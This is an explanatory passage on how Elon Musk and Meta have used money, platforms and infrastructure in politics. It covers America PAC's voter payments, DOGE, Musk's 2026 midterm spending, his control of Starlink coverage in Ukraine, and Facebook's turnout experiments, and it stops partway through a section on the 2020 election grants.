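In October 2024 America PAC offered registered voters in seven swing states $47, and later $100, to sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Fortune (2025) reports that signers could also earn money for each voter they referred. The petition had no legal force, but it gave the group contact details for people likely to favour Trump. Musk then announced that each day until the election, one signer would receive $1 million. Wright and Leeds-Matthews calculate that the payments cost Musk more than $50 million.

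Federal law forbids paying people to register or to vote. America PAC paid for signatures, but only registered voters qualified, so an unregistered Trump supporter had a financial reason to register. The main court cases addressed other questions.

Larry Krasner, the Democratic district attorney of Philadelphia, sued to stop the giveaway as an illegal lottery. Musk's lawyers replied that nobody won by chance. At a hearing the day before the election, one of them said the group already knew who would receive the last two payments, according to WHYY's *Elon Musk’s $1 million-a-day voter sweepstakes can proceed, a Pennsylvania judge says*. Judge Angelo Foglietta let the giveaway go on. In a written opinion described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), he accepted that the group had vetted the recipients and expected them to act as its spokespeople, which in effect made them employees, and he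 wrote that Krasner had offered little evidence to the contrary.

That defence exposed Musk to a different lawsuit. He had said publicly that the group would choose winners at random, so people who signed in hope of a prize could argue that he had deceived them. In August 2025 federal judge Robert Pitman in Texas allowed one signer's fraud claim to proceed, Reuters (2025) reported. America PAC's director testified the following February that Musk's wording had surprised him because it did not match the programme they had discussed with lawyers. A magistrate judge then recommended that the claim continue and said it was an open question whether Musk had spoken recklessly, according to Hiru News.

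A federal judge in Michigan dismissed a similar suit because the plaintiffs had not shown that the giveaway injured them (Eslinger, *Musk Beats Attorney's $1M PAC Giveaway Fraud Suit*, 2025). In Pennsylvania, people who say America PAC never paid them in full for signatures and referrals have largely survived attempts to dismiss their cases (Mealey's, *Putative Class Claims Over America PAC Payments Again Largely Survive Dismissal*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether the payments amounted to buying registrations.

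### The December 2024 spending bill

Musk used X against Congress before he held any office. On 17 December 2024 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, released a bill of more than 1,500 pages that he had negotiated with Democrats. It would have kept the government open until March and added about $100 billion in disaster aid. Without a new law, funding would run out at the end of 20 December.

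Before dawn on 18 December Musk wrote on X that the bill should not pass. He posted about it more than a hundred times that day and said that any member of Congress who voted for it deserved to lose the next election. The threat was credible because he had just spent $290 million on the election. Several of his claims were false. For example, he shared a post alleging a 40% pay rise for members of Congress, when the most they could have received was 3.8%. Republican members reported a flood of calls from constituents. That afternoon Trump and the vice-president-elect, JD Vance, also came out against the bill, and Johnson then dropped it.

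Trump then demanded that a replacement also suspend the legal limit on government borrowing. Musk supported the new version, but it failed in the House by 235 votes to 174, with 38 Republicans voting against it. On 20 December the House passed a third bill without the borrowing provision, and the Senate passed it within hours.

Musk had helped defeat a bill within a day, but he and Trump could not get the replacement they wanted. It is hard to tell how much Musk contributed to the bill's defeat, since many conservatives already disliked it and Trump's opposition would probably have been enough to defeat it. But Musk spoke first, and his posts made it politically risky for Republicans to defend the bill while Trump was still publicly silent.

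Musk said he objected to waste. Some Democrats suspected another motive, because the final law omitted limits on US investment in Chinese technology, and Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai. They produced no evidence that Musk had asked for the limits to be removed, and the final law also dropped most of the original bill's other additions.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Despite its name, DOGE was not a federal department, which only Congress can create. Trump renamed a White House technology unit, the US Digital Service, and set up a temporary organisation inside it that was due to end on 4 July 2026. He told each agency to form a DOGE team and to give the renamed unit access to its unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law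 allowed. The agencies kept the legal power to dismiss staff and cancel contracts.

Musk joined as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who serve no more than 130 days in a year. They can keep their outside jobs, and most file their financial disclosures confidentially. In February a White House official told a court that Musk was only an adviser to the president, did not work for the DOGE service and had no authority to make decisions. About two weeks later, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. The difference matters because the Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal authority to hold a properly created office, and the most senior of them need Senate approval.

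#### Access and cuts

DOGE staff quickly gained access to the Treasury system that makes most federal payments, the personnel records held by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and Social Security files on nearly everyone in the country. The government said they needed the data to find fraud and replace old software. Critics feared that DOGE staff could block payments Congress had approved or misuse private information. In January 2026, the Justice Department admitted in court that a DOGE member at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement about voter data with a group that wanted to overturn election results. The agency said it had no evidence that anyone had passed data to the group.

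At the end of January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered almost all federal civilian workers pay until September if they resigned. Its email had the same subject line, "Fork in the Road", as the ultimatum Musk had sent to Twitter's staff in 2022. About 150,000 federal workers accepted the offer. Including dismissals, retirements and ordinary departures as well, more than 300,000 of about 2.4 million workers left the government during 2025.

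The largest single target was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. Musk wrote in early February that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". Within weeks the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. A modelling study in *The Lancet* projected that cuts on this scale could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The figure depends on how far other donors step in, but no other decision linked to DOGE has a comparable estimated toll.

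#### Claimed and verified savings

During the campaign, Musk said he could cut at least $2 trillion from annual federal spending, which was then a little under $7 trillion. He later lowered the goal to $1 trillion, and in April 2025 told the cabinet he expected $150 billion. By that autumn, DOGE claimed savings of $214 billion on its website.

Reporters who checked DOGE's claimed savings against federal contract records could confirm only a small fraction of them. *Politico* examined cancelled contracts for which DOGE claimed $32.7 billion in savings and found about $1.4 billion. At the end of 2025, the *New York Times* checked the 40 largest items on DOGE's list and judged 28 wrong, including the 13 largest. One early entry listed an $8 million contract as $8 billion.

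The main problem was that DOGE counted the whole unused ceiling of a cancelled contract as a saving. Federal contracts often have a ceiling, which is the most an agency may ever spend under them. Suppose a contract has a ceiling of $100 million, and the agency has committed $20 million and spent $15 million of that. Cancelling the contract recovers at most the remaining $5 million of committed money, but DOGE's method could count $80 million or more, including money the agency might never have spent.

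Total federal spending rose by about 4% in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of the budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, so even well-run cuts to contracts and staff would have been unlikely to reduce the total. Musk said in December 2025 that DOGE had been only somewhat successful and that he would not do it again.

#### Conflicts of interest

Musk was advising on cuts to a government that paid and regulated his companies. The *Washington Post* calculated that the companies had received at least $38 billion in federal contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over two decades. Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee estimated that they faced up to $2.37 billion in possible penalties from federal agencies when Trump took office. That estimate is based on some of the worst outcomes in cases that might have ended without a penalty.

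Several of the cuts affected those regulators. The agency that investigates crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software lost some of its few specialists in automated vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration dismissed staff who reviewed devices such as the brain implants made by Musk's company Neuralink, then later rehired some of them. DOGE also entered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP" with a picture of a tombstone. The bureau would have overseen the payment service that X was planning.

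A federal employee, even a temporary one, commits a crime by taking part in an official matter that affects his own finances, unless he has a waiver. The White House said that Musk would recuse himself if a conflict arose, leaving him to decide when one did. No public evidence shows that he ordered a particular decision to help one of his companies. Most of the staff cuts were at agencies he had no business with, so the agencies that regulate his companies may have been cut only as part of the wider reductions. But his financial disclosure was confidential and there was no outside check on his recusals, so the public could not rule out self-dealing.

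#### The courts

Judges slowed DOGE more often than they stopped it. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably acted as an unconfirmed officer of the United States when DOGE dismantled USAID. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later, finding that agency officials had approved or carried out the key steps. By then most of the agency's staff and programmes had gone.

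A lower court barred DOGE from most Social Security records, but the Supreme Court restored its access in June 2025 while the case continued. Other judges restricted and later reopened DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems. Some rulings against DOGE came too late to affect what it did. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an October 2026 ruling that DOGE's access to sensitive data at OPM had been illegal, which came 17 months after Musk left the government.

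Musk left more because of the 130-day limit and trouble at Tesla than because of any court ruling. Protesters gathered at Tesla showrooms, and the company's profit in the first quarter of 2025 fell 71% from a year before. Musk told investors in April that he would spend much less time on DOGE, and he left at the end of May. In November the head of OPM said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

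### Wisconsin, the break with Trump and the return

While still in government, Musk tried to influence an election to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, where liberals had a 4–3 majority. He and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Musk campaigned in Green Bay, where he handed out two $1 million cheques. He said the court might redraw the state's congressional districts and so decide which party controlled the House. Critics noted that Tesla was suing Wisconsin over a law that stopped it from opening its own dealerships.

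On 1 April 2025 the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by ten points. Democrats had made Musk the villain of their campaign, and many commentators read the result as a backlash against him. But a liberal had won the previous contest for the court, in 2023, by 11 points without Musk's involvement. Musk's money may have helped Schimel about as much as his presence hurt, or neither may have mattered much. In May Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*).

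Musk and Trump fell out days after Musk left office. Musk called the president's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would add trillions to the national debt. Trump replied that Musk was angry about losing subsidies for electric cars, and threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat the same day. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it could not do without most of them.

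After Congress passed the bill, Musk announced a new party, the America Party, on 5 July 2025. He said it would aim for a handful of seats and hold the balance of power in Congress, but he never built it. Election filings later showed that in late June, during the quarrel, he had given $5 million each to Trump's super PAC and to the main Republican super PACs for the House and the Senate. His pause in political giving lasted two months, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He’d Stop Political Spending*.

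By the end of the year Musk had appeared with Trump again and dined at the White House. In 2026 he accompanied the president to China. That July Trump's political adviser, James Blair, said in Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026) that America PAC had been an essential partner in 2024, and he welcomed its return. Neither Musk nor Trump had obviously changed his mind about the other's policies, but Republicans needed money and canvassers, and Musk still owned companies that depended on federal contracts and approvals.

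### The 2026 midterms

OpenSecrets counted $445.5 million from Musk up to 14 October 2026, according to Cameron (2026) in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*. That was about three times as much as the next largest donor gave. Other published totals are higher, mostly for two reasons. The *New York Times*, which counted $474 million, also used state filings, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘I’ve done enough’*. Federal filings in December then added $40.9 million from the last weeks of the race. Adding that sum to the OpenSecrets figure gives the $486 million that Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) takes from Bloomberg, and adding it to the *Times* figure gives the $515 million in EFE's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026). America PAC refunded Musk $20.3 million after the election.

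Mesa's breakdown of the money up to mid-October shows where most of it went:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | Republican turnout, with a large field campaign in Texas |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Republican candidates for the Senate |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Republican candidates for the House |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas |
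| A super PAC in Kentucky | $10 million | Nate Morris, who did not become the Republican nominee |

More than $200 million went to help Paxton, the Texas attorney general. Much of it went indirectly, with Musk giving $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which passed the same amount to another group, Texas PAC. Texas PAC's advertisements were already dominating the state's airwaves when Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) identified Musk as the donor in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton* on 15 October, less than three weeks before election day.

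Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Governor Greg Abbott also lost, though Musk had given his campaign about $5 million. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans and won both chambers of Congress, according to ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he’s not MAGA* (2026). Musk backed 106 candidates, and 44 of them lost, according to a BBC count cited in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026).

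### Why a lost race does not show that money had no effect

The effect of a donation is the difference between the actual result and what the result would have been without it. If a candidate would have lost by eight points but loses by five after $200 million of help, the money improved the margin by three points without changing who won. Musk made this argument himself when he said that the results might have been "much worse" without his spending. He may be right, but he has no way of knowing. The same uncertainty undermines his claim to have won the 2024 election for Trump, because the victory alone doesn't show what would have happened without his money.

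Counting wins and losses across many races does not show how much Musk's spending mattered. Donors send emergency money to candidates who are already in trouble, as Musk did in Texas, so heavy spending can coincide with losing even if the money helps. Many of the winning candidates he backed may also have held safe seats. To measure the effect, America PAC would have had to skip a random selection of neighbourhoods and compare turnout there with turnout where it canvassed.

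There are good reasons to think Musk's last $100 million in Texas had little effect. Advertising in the Senate race passed $500 million, and by then most voters had seen plenty of both candidates. Talarico, the Democrat, also raised $64 million in the third quarter against Paxton's $18 million, and his money went further because candidates can buy television time at lower rates than outside groups. Some of Musk's money may even have helped Talarico, who told voters that Musk was trying to buy Texas. The national mood was also against the Republicans, with Trump's approval low over the economy and the war with Iran.

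Donations can buy more than votes. Alex Keena, a political scientist whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks large donors mainly influence which subjects a party talks about and pursues. Whatever happened in 2026, a party that hopes for another $500 million from Musk in 2028 has a reason to avoid offending him. Donations can also secure access to officials, as they probably did after 2024, when Musk, the largest donor, received a post at the centre of government.

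But losing makes that access less useful. From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees that can subpoena witnesses and documents, and Trump cannot veto those subpoenas as he can their bills. Democrats have promised to investigate Musk's companies and his time in government, and have signalled that they would closely scrutinise a possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla.

### Musk's account of his motives

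In 2024 Musk said he was backing Trump to protect free speech, control immigration and cut regulation. He argued that Democrats would give citizenship to illegal immigrants in the swing states and never lose again. He made a similar argument four days before the 2026 midterms, in a post summarised in *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026). He wrote that if Democrats won the presidency and Congress in 2028, they would make Puerto Rico and Washington, DC, states, legalise everyone living in the country illegally and enlarge the Supreme Court. He said this would create a permanent one-party state, and that the only way to prevent it was to have 51 Republican senators in 2029.

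In an interview on 18 November, Musk called himself ideologically moderate and said he would not want a Republican supermajority either. He had aimed to stop any one party from controlling the presidency, the House and the Senate at the same time, and he said that this had failed, according to The New Indian Express' *'Feel pretty foolish'* (2026).

This account fits his Senate spending better than his House spending. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers before the midterms, so someone who simply wanted divided government in 2026 would have helped the Democrats. But senators elected in 2026 will serve until January 2033 and could check a Democratic president elected in 2028. The account does not explain the $30 million for House Republicans, whose terms will end before the winner of the 2028 election takes office.

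Fear of Democratic rule could still explain both Musk's election spending and his government post. So could his business interests, since his companies need federal contracts, launch licences and merger approvals, and he may well see no difference between the two motives. He told an interviewer that he would spend less if he had the chance again.

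## Starlink in Ukraine: one owner's control of a wartime network

Musk could use his control of Starlink without persuading anyone, whereas his posts and donations had to sway voters or members of Congress before they changed anything. Ukraine's army relies on SpaceX's satellites for much of its communication, so a decision about where they work affects where the army can fight effectively.

### How SpaceX controls coverage

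Starlink consists of thousands of satellites in low orbit, which exchange internet traffic with small dishes on the ground called terminals. SpaceX can limit the service from its own offices in at least three ways:

- By area: the satellites serve only those patches of ground that SpaceX has opened, a practice known as geofencing. A terminal that crosses the boundary loses its connection.
- By terminal: each one has its own identifier and account, so SpaceX can block one dish while another beside it keeps working.
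- By speed: the network can drop any terminal that moves faster than a set limit. This barely affects a dish on a roof but can disable one on a drone.

Ukraine came to depend on Starlink within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. On the day of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. Soldiers used it to share video from drones and direct artillery. Ukraine's sea drones, which are small unmanned boats, also carry Starlink antennas. Operators use the antennas to steer the boats and identify targets on video, according to Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's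 entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and added that he never would.

### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. The public learned of Musk's part in this a year later, from a biography by Walter Isaacson. Isaacson wrote in the original passage, which Snopes (2023) reproduces, that Musk secretly told his engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

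Musk objected that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in the area and "did not deactivate anything", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk refused when they asked him to enable it. Isaacson said he had misunderstood when Musk made the decision. Musk now told him that he had only reaffirmed an existing policy that night, KTVZ reported.

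Both men therefore agree that Ukraine asked for coverage during the operation and that Musk said no. It is unclear how the boundary came to be there. The *Washington Post*, which had published an excerpt from the book, said in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast. That suggests somebody had once switched it on, which Musk denies. The date of the policy also rests on Musk's word. Isaacson admitted the mistake in an interview for Fox News' *'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike*, but thought it came to "the same point", since Musk had decided not to allow Starlink to be used for the attack. The correction still matters a good deal, because cutting off an ally's boats in the middle of an attack would have been sabotage, whereas Musk declined to extend service to a place where it had not been working.

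Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" if he had agreed. Isaacson wrote that Musk feared a nuclear war, partly because of a conversation with a Russian ambassador some weeks earlier, according to the *Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Walter Isaacson Calls Into Question the Accuracy of His Own Book*. Musk also said in September 2023 that US sanctions on Crimea barred him from enabling service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

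On 29 October 2022 Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol anyway, with aerial drones and drone boats, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. In hindsight this counts against Musk's judgement, but it does not show that his fear was unreasonable at the time. President Biden was also publicly warning of nuclear war that month, and his administration was refusing to send Ukraine long-range missiles.

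### The reported order at Kherson

The second episode of 2022 is more serious, if it happened as described, because it involved coverage that Ukrainian troops were already using. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the command said Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices to cut coverage in several areas, including Kherson, according to the Reuters account carried in The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). The engineer, Michael Nicolls, told colleagues "We have to do this", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*.

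Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the shutdown probably also reached Russian-held territory further east in the Donetsk region, as RBC-Ukraine noted. Ukrainian forces trying to encircle Russian troops near the town of Beryslav lost communications and the use of some drones, and the encirclement failed. The reported motive was again fear of nuclear escalation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

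SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong. No written order has come to light, and the report's three sources are anonymous. The outages are better documented, because the *Financial Times* reported in early October 2022 that Ukrainian troops were losing Starlink along the front. Musk replied that what was happening on the battlefield was classified. An innocent explanation was plausible then, because SpaceX had geofenced the front line to keep Russian troops off the network, and Ukrainian units that advanced quickly could cross the boundary before anyone moved it. That could explain many of the outages, but not an order to shut off service in an area where the terminals were working.

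Nobody has measured the shutdown's military effect. It did not stop Ukraine from retaking Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November. It could have delayed Ukraine's advance and led to more Ukrainian deaths, or let some Russian troops escape, but no public evidence separates its effects from those of anything else that may have gone wrong in the offensive.

### Contracts, substitutes and limits on Russian use

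Governments responded by trying to replace donated service with paid contracts. SpaceX had donated much of the early service, although the United States, Poland and others paid for many of the terminals. In September 2022 it asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, saying it could not go on paying indefinitely. Musk withdrew the request in October after it became public, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. By December 2024 Ukraine's forces also had access to Starshield, a secure version of the service that SpaceX sells to governments. Germany pays for the current contract, which runs until April 2027, according to a journalist's sources cited in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

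European governments also looked for substitutes, especially after February 2025, when Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine into a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the report. Germany was already paying for Ukraine to use the satellites of the French company Eutelsat, but in April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals in the country, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. It also had only about 650 satellites in low orbit, a small fraction of SpaceX's number. France became Eutelsat's largest shareholder later that year. The European Union has commissioned its own network of about 290 satellites, IRIS², which it planned to bring into full service around 2030. Europe could therefore provide a backup for Ukraine's most important links but could not replace Starlink.

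Ukraine gained some control over the network in 2026, because it needed SpaceX's help against Russia. Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that Russian troops had been using Starlink for stationary communications since at least the end of 2023, and began guiding drones with it on a large scale in December 2025. On 26 January 2026 one such drone circled over Kyiv for hours. Since 2 February, SpaceX has blocked all terminals in Ukraine except those Ukraine has put on a whitelist. SpaceX also cuts off ordinary terminals once they move slightly faster than 70 kilometres per hour, but special military accounts are exempt. A Russian agent still managed to register more than a thousand terminals, but the system gives Ukraine's government a formal say over who uses the network.

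Ukraine still has no say over where Starlink works. SpaceX does not provide service over Russia, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's defence ministry had sought Trump's approval and more than $1 billion to use Starlink there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news report *Маск не дозволив Україні використовувати Starlink для знищення російських пускових установок*, from УНН, said Musk himself had refused a request to use the network against Russian missile launchers, again because of the risk of escalation.

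### The speed limit of October 2026

The contracts were supposed to settle who decides how the network is used, but in mid-October 2026 Ukraine's Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved. These terminals should have been exempt from the speed limits. Units reported failures at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour. SpaceX soon raised the threshold to about 160, which was still too low for some of the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that it was coping and had expected this to happen eventually.

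Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in a letter to Musk (2026) that the disruption lasted from 13 to 24 October and that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that time. It is unknown how many got through because of the speed limit. On 24 October Zelensky said the service was back to the speeds Ukraine needed, but one of his advisers, Serhii Beskrestnov, said the cap of 100 miles per hour remained (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). On 12 November Zelensky said the restrictions had returned. SpaceX denied making any change.

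Nobody has accepted responsibility for the October limit. Two US officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was then pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries because fuel prices were high before the midterms. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides on any limits, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied that the White House had ordered it and said such decisions were SpaceX's. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pointed to the company's terms of service. Other sources said the decision was Musk's, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* and a *Wall Street Journal*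 report summarised in Enikos' *Wall Street Journal* (2026). Some of these accounts could be true together, since Musk could have proposed the limit and someone in the White House could have approved it, which would let each side say that the other had decided.

Musk's own explanations are hard to reconcile with his claim that the government was in charge. On 24 October he wrote that Ukraine's army had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that "that loophole was closed last week". Three days later, Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026) reported his further argument that if Starlink guided offensive strikes, Russia could treat the satellites as fair targets, and the debris from destroying them could make space unusable. This is a reasonable concern for the owner of a satellite company, but he raised it to explain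 a policy he says he does not set. Beskrestnov disputed Musk's premise, saying that existing limits already kept Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- or long-range strikes.

The name Starshield causes some of the confusion. The US government owns some dedicated Starshield satellites, but Ukraine's service runs over the ordinary Starlink ones. In a letter to Musk, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argues that this arrangement gives SpaceX no right to change a service the government has bought, and asks whether SpaceX was "making these life-or-death decisions on its own initiative" (Himes, 2026). A contract can settle who is entitled to decide, but SpaceX still runs the software, and its customers may be unable to tell who gave an instruction.

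Himes, who is due to become the committee's chairman in January 2027, has threatened to withhold funds for systems that SpaceX builds for the government. Mollman (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* that he could do this by attaching conditions to the annual intelligence bill, but it is unclear whether enough members would support him. The US military depends on SpaceX for launches and communications, so Congress would struggle to punish the company without harming the military.

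### Refusing to take part, or exercising power?

The Crimea decision was mainly a refusal to take part in a war. SpaceX had no known obligation to extend its network for an attack, sanctions gave it a legal reason not to, and a company that joins an operation may share the consequences. Musk had also helped Ukraine more than almost any other private citizen by supplying the network. There is no good evidence that he sought money or favours from Russia in return for refusing.

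The reported order at Kherson is harder to defend on those grounds. Troops had planned around a service they already had, and withdrawing it without warning put them in danger. The order was also a political judgement about how much risk of nuclear war was worth taking to recover Ukrainian land. On 3 October 2022, within days of the reported shutdown, Musk proposed a peace plan on Twitter under which Russia would keep Crimea and Ukraine would become neutral. The plan and the order could both have come from a sincere fear of nuclear war. But an owner who overrides a government's military plans is exercising power over it whatever his motive, so refusing to take part was also a political act.

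People could resist Musk's other means of influence by leaving X or voting against the candidates he funded. But if the Reuters account is right, he needed only a few engineers to carry out his order at Kherson, and Ukraine's government had no chance to argue or appeal before it took effect. The public did not learn of the order for almost three years.

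## Meta's role in elections and its changes of content rules

Facebook has measured its own effect on turnout in a US election, through a randomised experiment on its adult users there. The result is the best available evidence of how much a platform can change turnout, and it helps in judging what Mark Zuckerberg and his company have since done in politics.

### The 61-million-person experiment

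On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly divided all American users aged 18 or over who visited the site into three groups. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe what each group saw at the top of the news feed:

- About 60 million people saw a "social message". It encouraged them to vote, linked to a page for finding polling places, and had an "I Voted" button with pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it.
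- About 611,000 people saw the same message without the friends' pictures.
- About 613,000 people saw no message.

Clicks on the button are weak evidence of voting, because people like to be seen as voters, so the researchers matched 6.3 million of the users to public voting records. Those who saw the social message were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.7 points. The message without pictures had no measurable effect, which suggests that seeing friends who had voted caused the increase.

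The message also affected people's friends. Bond and colleagues defined "close friends" as those who interacted most with each other on the site, about ten of the average user's 149 Facebook friends. For each close friend who saw the social message, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable influence on voting.

An effect of 0.39 percentage points on 6.3 million people is about 25,000 extra votes. The voting records came from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.4 gives roughly 60,000 votes nationwide. Bond and colleagues add 280,000 votes from close friends, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. The estimate for close friends is less certain. When the researchers reshuffled the groups at random to see what chance alone would produce, they got per-friend effects of up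 to 0.17 points, not far below the 0.22 they had observed.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the test during the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). They could distinguish the effect from chance only after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. They estimated that the test added 90,000 votes directly and another 180,000 through close friends.

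Both experiments measured whether people voted, not whom they supported. Meta's 2020 feed experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes, but a platform can change an election result by getting more of one side's supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind.

### What a selective message could do

A reminder to vote gives neither party an advantage if it reaches both parties' supporters equally and works equally well on both. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain described a partisan version in the New Republic article *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. In his hypothetical, Zuckerberg favours one candidate, uses people's "likes" to predict their politics, and leaves the reminder out of the feeds of those who disagree with him. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering".

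A simple formula gives the direct gain:

net votes = people shown the message × effect per person × (share backing the favoured candidate − share backing the rival)

Suppose that Facebook shows the message only to a million people in one state who it thinks support a particular candidate, and that it is right about 80% of them. With the 2010 effect, that candidate gains 1,000,000 × 0.0039 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2,340 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. On the same assumptions, showing the message to about 230,000 people would have covered that margin, or about 373,000 with the smaller effect from 2012.

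Very few important elections are that close. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020, one of the narrowest margins of that election. To change that result with the 2012 effect, Facebook would have had to reach about 2.7 million people, more than voted for either candidate in the state. This generously assumes that every person the message brought out also brought out two friends with the same mix of political views. A longer campaign of messages might do more than a single reminder on election day, but the experiments did not test one.

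There is no evidence that Facebook used its "I Voted" button selectively to help a party, but the company made this hard to check. According to Nextgov's *Can Facebook's 'I Voted' Button Really Skew an Election?* (2014), Facebook said every user would get the button in 2012 but kept experimenting, and some people saw it only late in the afternoon. A Facebook executive blamed the gaps on software bugs and said they were entirely random. In *Platform transience* (2019), Barrett and Kreiss collected journalists' accounts of the button from nine countries between 2014 and 2016. Its design varied, and Facebook did not explain the differences or disclose who had seen which version. The company said in 2014 that it had stopped testing the button in the United States, and by 2016 it had made the button harder to find. Barrett and Kreiss think press scrutiny probably caused these changes.

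Zittrain thought the main protection was that users would abandon a company they caught cheating. But people who never receive a reminder may not know that others did, so they may not know to complain. He still opposed a legal ban, because the US Constitution protects a company's choices about how to present information. He suggested instead that governments offer tax breaks or legal immunities to companies that promise, as a lawyer must, not to use what they know about people for their own purposes.

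### The 2020 election grants

In 2020 Zuckerberg influenced how the election was run with his own fortune rather than with Facebook. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a Chicago nonprofit that passed the money to local election offices. They gave another $50 million to the Center for Election Innovation and Research, according to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections*. The pandemic had made elections more expensive, since officials needed protective equipment, temporary staff and machines to process postal ballots. Supporters of the grants said Congress had not provided enough money.

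*Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* (Lal and Thompson, 2024) traced where CTCL's money went. Any local government that ran elections could apply, and CTCL funded every eligible applicant. The median county received $0.81 per adult resident, which raised a typical election budget by about 10%. But Democratic areas were far more likely to apply. About 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton had won 75% of the two-party vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with about 30% of counties where Donald Trump had won 75%.

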